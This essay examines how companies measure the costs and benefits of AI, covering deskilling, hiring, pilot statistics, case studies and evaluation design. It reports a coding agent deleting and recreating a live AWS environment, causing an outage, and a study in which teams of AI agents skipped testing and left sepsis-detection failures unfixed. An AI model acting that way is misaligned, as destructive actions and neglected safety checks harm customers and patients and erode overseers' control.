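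The most skilled workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these workers may see little point in writing a better reply when an adequate one is already on the screen. If so, they are leaving some of their judgement unused, and a company that looked only at the average would miss this because newer staff gained much more.

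### When people learn from AI and when they don't

The support workers still did the job themselves. They used only about 38% of the suggestions on average, so they had to judge each one, and they soon saw how the customer reacted. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution makes fewer decisions and gets less practice.

Starting skill probably matters too. New support workers could learn from an assistant whose suggestions reflected how the best staff handled chats. The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had less to learn from AI and had good habits they could lose. The kind of skill may also matter, since a worker can pick up a helpful phrase by copying it but cannot learn to debug that way. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from what they measured, because a worker can learn to finish chats faster without understanding the product any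 better.

This reading of the results is plausible but not established, because no single study varied all these conditions. The part about how people use AI has the best support. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later scored lower on unaided tests, but a version designed to guide them did less harm. The trial's researchers chose how the AI behaved, so differences in student motivation cannot explain the result.

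Nobody knows yet whether doctors who train with AI learn to manage without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better work, but the study included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that trainees detect more adenomas while AI is on. It named their later unaided performance as the priority for research.

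### If AI does the juniors' work, who becomes the expert?

Junior staff learn partly by doing simple tasks, and those are often the tasks a company can most easily count as automated. Suppose a firm has 20 experienced accountants who check AI-prepared accounts, and a tenth of them leave each year. It hires four juniors a year, who take five years to train, and half of them stay, which is enough to replace the two experts who leave. Then AI takes over most of the junior work, and the firm cuts its hiring to one junior a year.

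The firm saves money at once, and for five years it still has 20 experts, because juniors it hired earlier are finishing their training. After that it gains only one new expert every two years. Ten years after the cut, it has about 14. It could recruit from competitors, but not if they have all made the same cut. But AI may need much less checking by then, in which case 14 could be plenty. A dashboard that counts this year's savings does not help the firm judge whether it will have enough experts.

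American payroll data suggest that fewer young people are starting out in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. It found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. An earlier version (2025) put the decline at 16% and found it mostly in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. The decline remained when they excluded technology firms.

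Economists disagree about the cause. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a job market in which companies are neither hiring nor firing much, which hurts people looking for a first job whether or not AI is involved. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A general hiring slump alone can't easily explain a lasting gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, but the more exposed occupations may share other traits, such as employers having overhired a few years earlier.

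Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

Both results could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers young people's employment in programming but is not counted as unemployed. The payroll figures are more relevant to the supply of future experts, because the graduate in the shop is not learning to check code.

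### Who measures unaided skill?

The evidence suggests that people's unaided ability can change while the usual metrics look fine, so a company that tracks only those metrics could easily miss the change. None of these studies shows managers ignoring a loss of skill while their dashboards look good. The payroll data do not include companies' reasons for hiring fewer young people, and the experiments took place outside ordinary workplaces.

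The Polish and Norwegian researchers could look for deskilling because clinics recorded what doctors found with and without AI. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), doctors at a Dutch hospital, have since proposed that hospitals track detection rates with and without AI separately. They also argue that some loss of practice is harmless if doctors use the attention they save for something better and keep the skills they need when AI fails or misleads them. A call centre could check for deskilling at almost no cost by looking at how its staff perform during AI outages, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did.

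Deliberate tests of skill without AI are hard to run because some people use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI still used it. In the second, after stricter instructions, about 25% did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure that people followed the rule. A company that only asked its staff not to use AI during a test might see high scores and wrongly conclude that nobody had lost any skill.

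## Do the metrics hide safety costs?

The company loses about two hours to each uncaught mistake in the 1,000 invoices. A few failures do far more damage, such as paying $2 million to a fraudster or giving a patient the wrong drug, and a company's usual metrics are worst at capturing those. An AI system saves a little on every task, so the savings reach the dashboard the same day. A severe failure may not happen for months, and tracing it to the system may take even longer. Customers or patients often bear the harm, which shows up in the company's accounts only if they sue or leave.

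### What a clean pilot can prove

Suppose an AI system saves $10 on each task but makes a mistake once in 10,000 tasks that costs $200,000. Suppose also that the people who used to do the work never made this mistake. The expected loss from the mistake is $200,000 ÷ 10,000, or $20 per task, so even after the $10 saving, the company loses $10 per task on average.

| Tasks | Saving on the dashboard | Expected cost of failures | Chance of no failure |
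|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 61% |
| 30,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | $1 million | $2 million | Almost none |

After a pilot of 5,000 tasks, the committee will most likely see $50,000 saved and no failures. If the company pilots 20 such systems, about 12 will show no failures, although they are just as dangerous as the other eight. The committee may also wrongly cancel a safe system. A system that fails once in a million tasks has an expected loss of only 20 cents a task and is well worth having, but if a failure occurs during the pilot, the committee will probably cancel it.

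A clean pilot does tell the company something about how often the system fails. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if there are no failures in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

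For 5,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is one failure in about 1,667 tasks. At that rate the expected loss would be $120 a task, so the pilot cannot rule out a loss 12 times as large as the saving. The system breaks even at one failure in 20,000 tasks. To be confident that the failure rate is lower than that, the company would need 60,000 tasks without a failure.

Real pilots often provide weaker evidence than the rule implies. The rule holds only if the pilot's tasks resemble the later ones, but companies tend to start with simple cases and attentive staff. It also requires that somebody notice every failure before the pilot ends.

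### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah reduces doctors' checks in stages as an AI system treats more patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how Nolla Health may use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In a second stage of 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

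If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious harm. A second stage of 500 patients without serious harm would lower the bound to 0.6%, or six patients in 1,000. Few regulators would accept a bound that high for a drug that could kill someone.

The schedule can still be reasonable because Utah has limited the harm that a bad prescription can do. The system treats only adults, excludes severe acne, offers no oral drugs and chooses only from treatments that the company has approved in advance. The most likely harm from a wrong cream is irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. If that costs a patient $100, a failure rate of 0.6% costs an average of 60 cents per patient. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Some of its users might otherwise get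 no treatment.

Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure is a poor measure of severe harm. If doctors disagree with 4% of prescriptions, they will reject about four of the first 100, perhaps mostly because they prefer another cream. A more serious danger is that the system mistakes another skin disease for acne and delays the right diagnosis. A doctor who reviews the same photo a day later might catch this, but a weekly sample could easily miss it. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors review a random tenth of 5,000 prescriptions, they have a 59% chance of seeing none of the five dangerous ones.

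Limiting the treatments does not settle who should oversee the system. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Injury rates at Texas City

Before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP took a good record on common accidents as evidence that it was preventing rare ones. The explosion and fire, on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, BP set up an independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries.

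The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, which can cause an explosion. BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates. The panel found that BP "mistakenly interpreted" this improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

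BP's injury figures may have been accurate, but they did not measure the risk of an explosion. A company can prevent falls with handrails and training while its pressure valves corrode. The panel also warned that a long period without a process accident can breed complacency, in which "people can forget to be afraid". It found that BP's systems did not ensure that refineries kept up with equipment inspections, tests of critical alarms and investigations of near misses. BP could have counted these lapses as signs of danger.

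The panel was told not to investigate the causes of the explosion, so its findings do not show that faith in injury rates led to the deaths. It also did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety spending to cut costs. The Chemical Safety Board did investigate the causes, and blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the company. Its recommendations to BP included using new indicators of safety performance and appointing a board member with expertise in process safety.

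A company that uses AI could make a similar mistake with its ordinary error rate. An AI agent that pays invoices may get fewer amounts wrong each month and still be just as easy to trick, with a forged email, into sending its whole balance to a stranger.

### Outages at Amazon

The dispute over several outages at Amazon in 2025 and 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide whether to count a failure against an AI system. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its AI coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. The report relied on four unnamed people.

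Amazon confirmed an outage to Reuters but said it affected a single cost-management service. In a public reply, Amazon said the outage was limited to one of its 39 regions and blamed user error, saying someone had set up access permissions wrongly. It said the same thing could have happened with any software tool, or by hand. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI, but Amazon calls that claim entirely false.

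The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. An agent can delete a live system only if somebody has given it permission, and the wrong permissions would have done no harm unless a person or an AI had made a destructive change. Amazon can reasonably blame the permissions, but a company deciding how much freedom to give its agents needs to know about both the permissions and the destructive change.

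In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times story that Ars Technica republished as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, writes that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting the note was for.

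Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have stopped one team's mistake from spreading so far. It also told Rogelberg (*Proceed with caution*, 2026) that, contrary to a Financial Times report, junior engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

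Amazon accepts that an engineer acted on bad AI advice before one of the outages. The claim that AI-assisted changes contributed to a longer series of incidents rests on press accounts of internal documents. No public evidence shows that Amazon's target for weekly AI use caused any of these incidents. However, a count of weekly users would have included the engineer who followed the bad advice.

How a company classifies an incident can also hide harm. If Amazon files the wiki incident under user error, a report on its AI tools will include the time they saved but not the outage. Blaming the whole outage on AI would also be misleading, since an engineer who read the old wiki directly might have made the same mistake.

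Prevention takes time too. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If these rules apply to all changes, they don't contradict Amazon's denial of special approvals for AI. The extra reviews will use up some of the hours engineers save by writing code faster.

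### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Former customers allege in a lawsuit that the American insurer UnitedHealth pressed staff to follow the predictions of an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of the standard public programme. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. According to The Hospitalist, it compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with the records of six million other patients.

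In *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two patients accuse UnitedHealth of wrongly denying care by using AI "in place of real medical professionals". They also allege that the company disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the AI's predictions, as quoted in *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*. The health-news outlet STAT had reported, citing internal documents, that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length (summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*).

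If the goal existed and applied to each patient, it left staff almost no room for judgement, because 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is about five hours. If it applied only to the average across many patients, staff could have approved a longer stay for one patient and a shorter one for another, but would still have faced pressure to keep the total down.

Such a goal would also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If nH Predict estimates 20 days and staff end payment on day 20, many patients will go home then, and the records will show a correct prediction. The company could not tell from those records which patients had needed 30 days. Those patients would end up in worse health, or they and their families would pay for the remaining days themselves.

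The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The Hospitalist explains that this rate is based on how many denials reviewers reversed on appeal, and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Suppose 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 succeed. The plaintiffs could report a 90% error rate, while the company could report that only 0.18% of its denials had to be reversed. Neither figure shows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some may be too ill to try.

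UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and each plan's terms, not on nH Predict, and that the suit has no merit. A judge let part of the case go ahead and later refused to narrow the search for evidence, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth Group opposed handing over more documents in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to disclose records about whether it had designed the algorithm to override doctors' judgement (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

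These procedural rulings do not establish that UnitedHealth set the 1% goal, punished staff or wrongly denied care. Potter (2026) points out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the 90% claim was nearly three years old when it circulated again as breaking news in September 2026.

### AI agents that leave safety to someone else

When several AI agents share a job, each can finish its own part while none makes sure the whole is safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the exercise, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to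 $1,000 or less.

The agents could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test data had sepsis. To catch 95% of those cases, the software had to treat at least 27 people, which puts the average cost at $1,445 or more. In some runs a single agent made the choice, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that all ran on the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, software written by a team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. A company that tracked only costs would have preferred the team's software, because missing more sepsis cases usually means treating fewer people. Counting completed tasks would not have revealed the problem either, since all eight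 coding agents could finish their parts.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams that did discover the problem were also less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, software built by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than software built by a team. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

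This fits diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else, though a statistical adjustment cannot prove that it caused the gap. The evidence was weaker in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, three points, so a company cannot assume that a model whose teams do well on one task will do well on another.

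Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, led to about a 26-point increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. Adding a safety specification written by the manager agent raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models. Similarly, BP's refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety, although many of its staff worked on it.

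The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the researchers designed the sepsis task so that safety and cost had to conflict. In many real jobs an agent can meet both goals, so the difference between one agent and a team may be much smaller.

### Human work fails too

People also cause outages, prescribe the wrong drugs and deny valid claims, so an AI system's failure rate means little without the human rate for the same work. The system that saves $10 a task loses money only if the people it replaces almost never fail. If they make the same $200,000 mistake once in 4,000 tasks, their expected loss is $50 a task, compared with $20 for the AI system. With the $10 saving, the company gains $40 a task by using the AI system. At 100,000 tasks a year, waiting a year for more evidence would cost the company $4 million.

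There are strong reasons not to judge AI by its accidents alone. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and AWS blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. That outage did far more damage than the December one linked to Kiro. Most dashboards also leave out the accidents that AI prevents, so better safety data could make some systems look more valuable.

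But the comparison needs a human failure rate, which is missing from all of these cases. Amazon would have to compare how often AI-assisted and other changes cause severe outages in systems of similar importance. For nH Predict, the comparison should be with denials that staff made without the algorithm. If appeals overturned 90% of those too, the lawsuit's figure would be better evidence about who appeals than about AI. In Utah, some patients would otherwise see a dermatologist and others would get no care, so the same prescription error rate could be too high for the first group and acceptable for the second.

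Clerks and an AI system can also have the same average failure rate but pose different risks. If 20 clerks each misread a rule now and then, their mistakes are scattered over the year. An AI system that misreads the rule may do so every time the rule applies until somebody notices, so 1,000 customers could lose a payment on the same day. The company can then correct the system once, which is easier than retraining 20 people. But it also has less reason to trust a pilot without failures, because 5,000 successful tasks are weak evidence if most were variations on the same few situations and the rule never came up.

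## Which measurement and incentive designs reduce the distortion?

A company can measure how often people fail at the same work as an AI system, and how long they take, by keeping a holdout group of comparable staff or cases without the system. Managers rarely want to withhold a useful tool permanently, but large rollouts take months anyway. If the company randomly chooses which teams go first, the teams still waiting can serve as the holdout group.

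### A rollout to 20 teams in random order

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to 20 customer-service teams of equal size, five teams each quarter. Before the rollout, the company records that it will measure cases resolved per person per week, counting only those where the customer does not get in touch again within 30 days. Someone with no stake in the project then draws lots to decide the order in which teams get the assistant. Each quarter, the company calculates each group's change since before the rollout, and subtracts the change in the waiting teams from the change in the teams with the assistant.

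| Quarter | Teams with the assistant | Their change in weekly cases | Change in waiting teams | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | +5.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 15 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 20 | +4.0 | No teams left | Unknown |

In the second quarter, people on teams with the assistant resolved five more cases a week than before, and people on the teams still waiting for it resolved three more. The assistant's average effect is therefore two cases a week, or 5% if people resolved 40 before. A manager who looked only at the teams with the assistant would have credited it with all five.

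The teams may employ hundreds of people, but the company randomly assigned only 20 teams, so its estimate is less precise than if it had assigned each person separately. If changes vary between teams with a standard deviation of two cases, the 95% interval for the second quarter runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 cases, so 20 teams are barely enough to detect a 5% gain.

Choosing the outcome beforehand matters because a sponsor who can pick from many outcomes afterward can nearly always find one that looks good. With ten unrelated outcomes, a tool with no effect has a 40% chance of appearing to change at least one of them at the usual 5% significance level.

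Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond relied largely on this kind of comparison to estimate their 15% gain in customer support. They compared workers who got the AI assistant at different times, though the order was mostly not random. Experiments can be expensive. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, cite an estimate of over $21 million for a randomised trial of American job training, which took seven years and covered only 16 of the programme's 620 centres. Much of the cost of such trials comes from following many people for months, so a company that already records its staff's work should pay far less.

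A sponsor can still bias the result by giving the first teams extra coaching. Staff in the waiting teams may also use AI on private accounts, since METR found that many developers no longer wanted to work without it. The company should measure how often this happens but keep each team in the group it was assigned by lot. Moving the keenest teams into the AI group would undo the random assignment.

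### When the assistant affects the waiting teams

The subtraction assumes that the assistant doesn't affect the teams without it. Suppose instead that teams with the assistant close cases too quickly, and many of the unhappy customers end up with the waiting teams. Without the assistant, every team would have gained four cases per person in the second quarter. Teams with it gained five, while the waiting teams, busy with extra customers, gained only three. The company would calculate an effect of two cases per person, although the assistant had added one case per person in half the teams and removed one in the other half, for no overall gain.

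Spillovers can also make the benefit look smaller than it is. Suppose teams with the assistant gained five cases, while the waiting teams gained three instead of two because they learned better replies from colleagues who had it. The assistant's effect on its users was three cases, but the company would again calculate two.

One remedy is to randomly assign the assistant to whole sites that rarely share customers, but this leaves fewer units to randomize. Another is to give the assistant to a few teams at some sites and most teams at others, then compare the teams still waiting for it across sites. In a 2013 study, Bruno Crépon and colleagues used a similar design to test job-search help for young graduates in 235 areas of France. Some of the gains for people who got help came at the expense of job seekers who did not. If a company's waiting teams do worse at the sites where most teams have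 the assistant, the company has good reason to suspect the same effect.

### Pairing speed with quality

If managers' careers depend on the outcome the company chose to measure, people will look for easy ways to raise it. A second measure that gets worse when people cheat on the first can make this harder. For example, a company can pair speed with the error rate, or the containment rate with the share of customers who get in touch again.

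INFORMS's *Beware the Metric Trap* (2025) describes a software team that wanted users to send more referral invitations. The team met its goal by filling in email addresses automatically, but the number of people who joined and became active hardly changed. The article recommends counting activated referrals as well, and adding a guardrail, such as the number of support tickets, to show whether something else is getting worse. It also warns that averages can hide problems. One company's average delivery time looked good while customers in its new, smaller markets were waiting longer. This advice is based on one practitioner's experience with software products, and the article doesn't test it.

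Averaging paired measures, such as containment and repeat contacts, into one score defeats the purpose of pairing them, because a call centre could offset more repeat calls by blocking more transfers to staff. The company would do better to set a ceiling on repeat contacts and ignore any gain in containment when they exceed it. People can game a ceiling too. If the company counts only repeat contacts within seven days, a bot could stay under the ceiling by telling customers to wait ten days before calling again.

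Each extra measure takes time to record. If 200 employees each spend five minutes a day recording something new, the company loses about 83 hours a week. Managers also have to divide their attention among more measures, and each new one can become a target that draws effort away from whatever remains unmeasured. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found less surrogation when managers' pay depended on several measures of one aim, but that doesn't justify a dashboard with 15. With that many, a manager can usually find one that has improved and overlook the kind of conflict they would notice between two.

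### Random audits and planted errors

Many errors never show up in a second measure because nobody reports them, so a company has to check for them. The imaginary company with 60,000 AI drafts could ask someone outside the departments that use the assistant to pick 400 at random and trace what happened to each. If colleagues had to repair 40, the repair rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. At 25 minutes each, repairs to all 60,000 drafts would take about 1,800 to 3,200 hours. The audit would take about 67 hours at ten minutes a draft. It wouldn't measure how long the drafts would have taken by hand, so the company would still need a holdout group for that.

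Good evidence for audits comes from outside AI. In 2007 the economist Benjamin Olken published an experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. But officials' relatives got more of the project jobs, so some of the corruption seems to have moved to where the auditors weren't looking. Staff whose drafts are audited for factual errors might similarly write vaguer drafts with fewer facts.

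A company can also check whether its reviewers still notice mistakes. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners spot them. An accounts department could plant 20 wrong invoices a month among its 1,000, then remove any missed ones before they go out. The clerk in the earlier example would catch about 16 at first, and about ten after two years of mostly clicking "approve". A monthly score can vary by two or three through luck alone, so the department should combine several months. It should also base the planted errors on mistakes the AI system has really made, or clerks will learn to spot only the planted kind.

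Staff who may have to work without AI need to be tested without it. Airlines test pilots regularly in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. An office could have staff do a few real cases without AI each quarter. Some will secretly use it anyway, as some participants did in Shen and Tamkin's preliminary studies, and they will have more reason to if a bad result could affect their pay.

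### Keeping diagnostic data apart from pay

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes a method for finding where groups of employees stall in adopting AI, without scoring individuals. It sorts people into five stages: those who have access but have not used the tool, those who have tried it, those who have used it in at least three different weeks, those who use it successfully for longer, multi-step work, and those who do so almost every week. The method reports results only for groups and treats data from fewer than 50 users or 60 days as insufficient.

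Young tested the method on simulated groups of 167 users. In two of the groups, at least 98% became regular users, so a count of active users would have made the two look almost identical. About a quarter of one group went on to deeper use, but nobody in the other did. The method flagged the second group as stuck, and its recommended response was to redesign that group's work rather than buy more licences.

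A single score can hide such differences even when it is based on detailed data. Two of Young's simulated groups each scored 49.9 out of 100. One used AI successfully for simple tasks, while the other tried harder tasks and succeeded only 34.5% of the time. The first group needs a better way to fit AI into its work and the second needs training, so Young always reports the stages and warning signs with the score.

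The method has not been validated on real employees. Young chose the thresholds and designed the simulated groups together, so the test shows only that the software can detect the problems it was built to detect. Young acknowledges this, and adds that an organisation that turns the scores into targets "should expect the measure to degrade accordingly". The software counts a session as multi-step if it has at least 12 turns, so an employee could appear to use AI more deeply by splitting one request into smaller ones.

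Reporting by group also protects individuals less than it seems, because the software must classify each person before adding up the group's results. If a manager can open the underlying records, or if a department head's bonus depends on the group's score, individuals are under pressure again. A company that wants accurate data should keep it from the people who write performance reviews, because officially excluding token counts from reviews did not reassure everyone at Amazon. Reducing the pressure also seems to help. At the Chinese medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied, padding fell in branches that halved the monthly quota of AI queries.

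Young's method also gives misleading results for agents that run on a schedule. A team that successfully hands its monthly report to such an agent will use the tool less, which looks like a team giving up on AI. Young suggests recording what happened to the agent's work instead, such as whether a person accepted it, overrode it or never reviewed it. This could expose a group that approves everything without looking, which would score highly under the current method. Young has not built this part. A click on "reviewed" would not prove that somebody had read the work, but planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them could.

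### Twenty years of revising job-training targets

A company is unlikely to choose the right measures at the first attempt. Courty and Marschke tracked the targets that the US Department of Labor set for local job-training centres from the early 1980s. The department wanted training to raise people's long-term earnings, but it needed results sooner, so it counted how many trainees had a job when a centre closed their case. Centres that beat their targets got modest budget increases.

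| Rule | How centres responded | What the department changed |
|---|---|---|
| Count jobs on the day a centre closes a case | Kept some people without jobs on the books for two or three years | Required centres to close cases after 90 days without training |
| Same count, with the 90-day limit | Closed cases as soon as people found work, and left the rest until day 90 | From 1990, measured work and pay over the next three months |
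| Three-month follow-up | Stayed in touch and offered childcare or transport until the three months were up | From 2000, followed people for six months and compared earnings before and after |
| Cost per trainee with a job | Favoured quick placements over longer training | Dropped the measure in 1990 |

Even with the 90-day limit, centres could choose a reporting date that made their results look better. Courty and Marschke estimate that the centres' employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if they had reported results on the day training ended. The centres that timed their reports the most produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. The researchers think that watching for the best date to report took resources away from training, though badly run centres may also have had more reason to time their reports.

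After 1990, gaming seems to have moved with the measurement date. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered a survey question about this said their staff had begun monitoring former trainees through the follow-up period. All of them said they offered no job placement or counselling after the third month. The later comparison of earnings before and after training is also flawed, because people's earnings often dip just before they enter training and would probably have risen anyway.

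Courty and Marschke conclude that the changes were probably improvements, and that an organisation can discover how people will game a measure only by trying it. A measure's close correlation with the real goal in past data is therefore not enough reason to adopt it. Marschke and Courty predict in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* that the correlation will change once the organisation starts to use the measure, and the published version (2003) reports job-training evidence consistent with their model.

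A company could watch for this by comparing its dashboard with its audits every few months. If teams that reported more hours saved also had more net hours saved in the January audit, but not in the July one, the dashboard figure has stopped being useful. INFORMS describes a lighter version, in which each team at a financial company brought one suspiciously good metric to a review every two months. The reviews uncovered software bugs and unclear definitions, and several times led the company to reset its goals. A company that changes a measure should also calculate the old one for a while, so that it can tell real improvement from the effect of the new formula.

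Courty and Marschke also suggest measuring results on a random date within a fixed period, much as tax authorities audit returns at random. A call centre could check for repeat contacts after a random interval of one to eight weeks, so that staff could not plan around a known cutoff. The researchers proposed random timing for job training but did not test it.

### Rules for extending a pilot

Before a trial starts, the company should write down which results would lead it to extend the system or stop using it. Otherwise, a committee can explain away any result it dislikes, and better data will not help.

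The savings figure should subtract the time colleagues lose and discount the best pilots' results for luck. In the earlier example, the discount for luck cut the winning pilot's saving from seven hours a week to three. If each user also takes up half an hour of colleagues' time a week, the net saving is 2.5 hours. The system needed to save four hours to be worth its price, so the company should not extend it yet. A sponsor who thinks the discount is too large can repeat the pilot with different staff.

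Stopping rules have to specify when the committee will look at the results. If researchers test for an effect at ten evenly spaced points in a trial and stop the first time a result is significant at the 5% level, a useless treatment will appear to have an effect about 19% of the time. A company that checks its dashboard every week and extends the system after the first good week has the same problem. It can set a single date for the decision, or require stronger evidence to extend the system early. It can reasonably stop using the system on weaker evidence of harm, depending on how bad the harm is.

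A pilot is usually too short to reveal rare disasters, as the rule of three shows, so the stopping conditions should include near misses. An agent's attempt to make an unauthorized payment should count against the system even if the bank blocks it.

Many large medical trials have an independent committee that sees the interim results and can recommend stopping. A company could give a similar role, with the power to halt a rollout, to someone outside the sponsoring team. That person needs different incentives from the team's, as well as a different manager. A finance director who has promised the board savings from AI, for example, may want a flattering number as much as the project's sponsor does. *Collaborative gaming*, a study of the Swedish labour-market administration, examines cases in which overseers and the people they oversee agree to game the system.

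An outsider can also be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but probably won't notice the benefits lost when they stop a useful system. The company should make them estimate what it could lose by waiting as well as the risk of going ahead. Caitlin Collins of Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, advises human-resources departments to tell executives whether to expand, continue or stop a project, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). This is sensible because an executive who gets only a chart of activity can interpret it in almost any way.

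### Paying for outcomes

A company can also try to pass the risk of a useless system to the vendor by paying only for results (outcome-based pricing) instead of paying for tokens or conversations whether or not they achieve anything (use-based pricing). The cost then depends heavily on what counts as a result.

Suppose a bot handles 10,000 conversations, and in 6,500 of them the customer leaves without asking for a person, either because the bot solved the problem or because the customer gave up.

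| Price | Cost per problem solved if the bot solves 4,000 | Cost per problem solved if the bot solves 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 per conversation | $1.25 | $5 |
| $2 per problem that an audit confirms as solved | $2 | $2 |
| $2 per customer who leaves without asking for a person | $3.25 | $13 |

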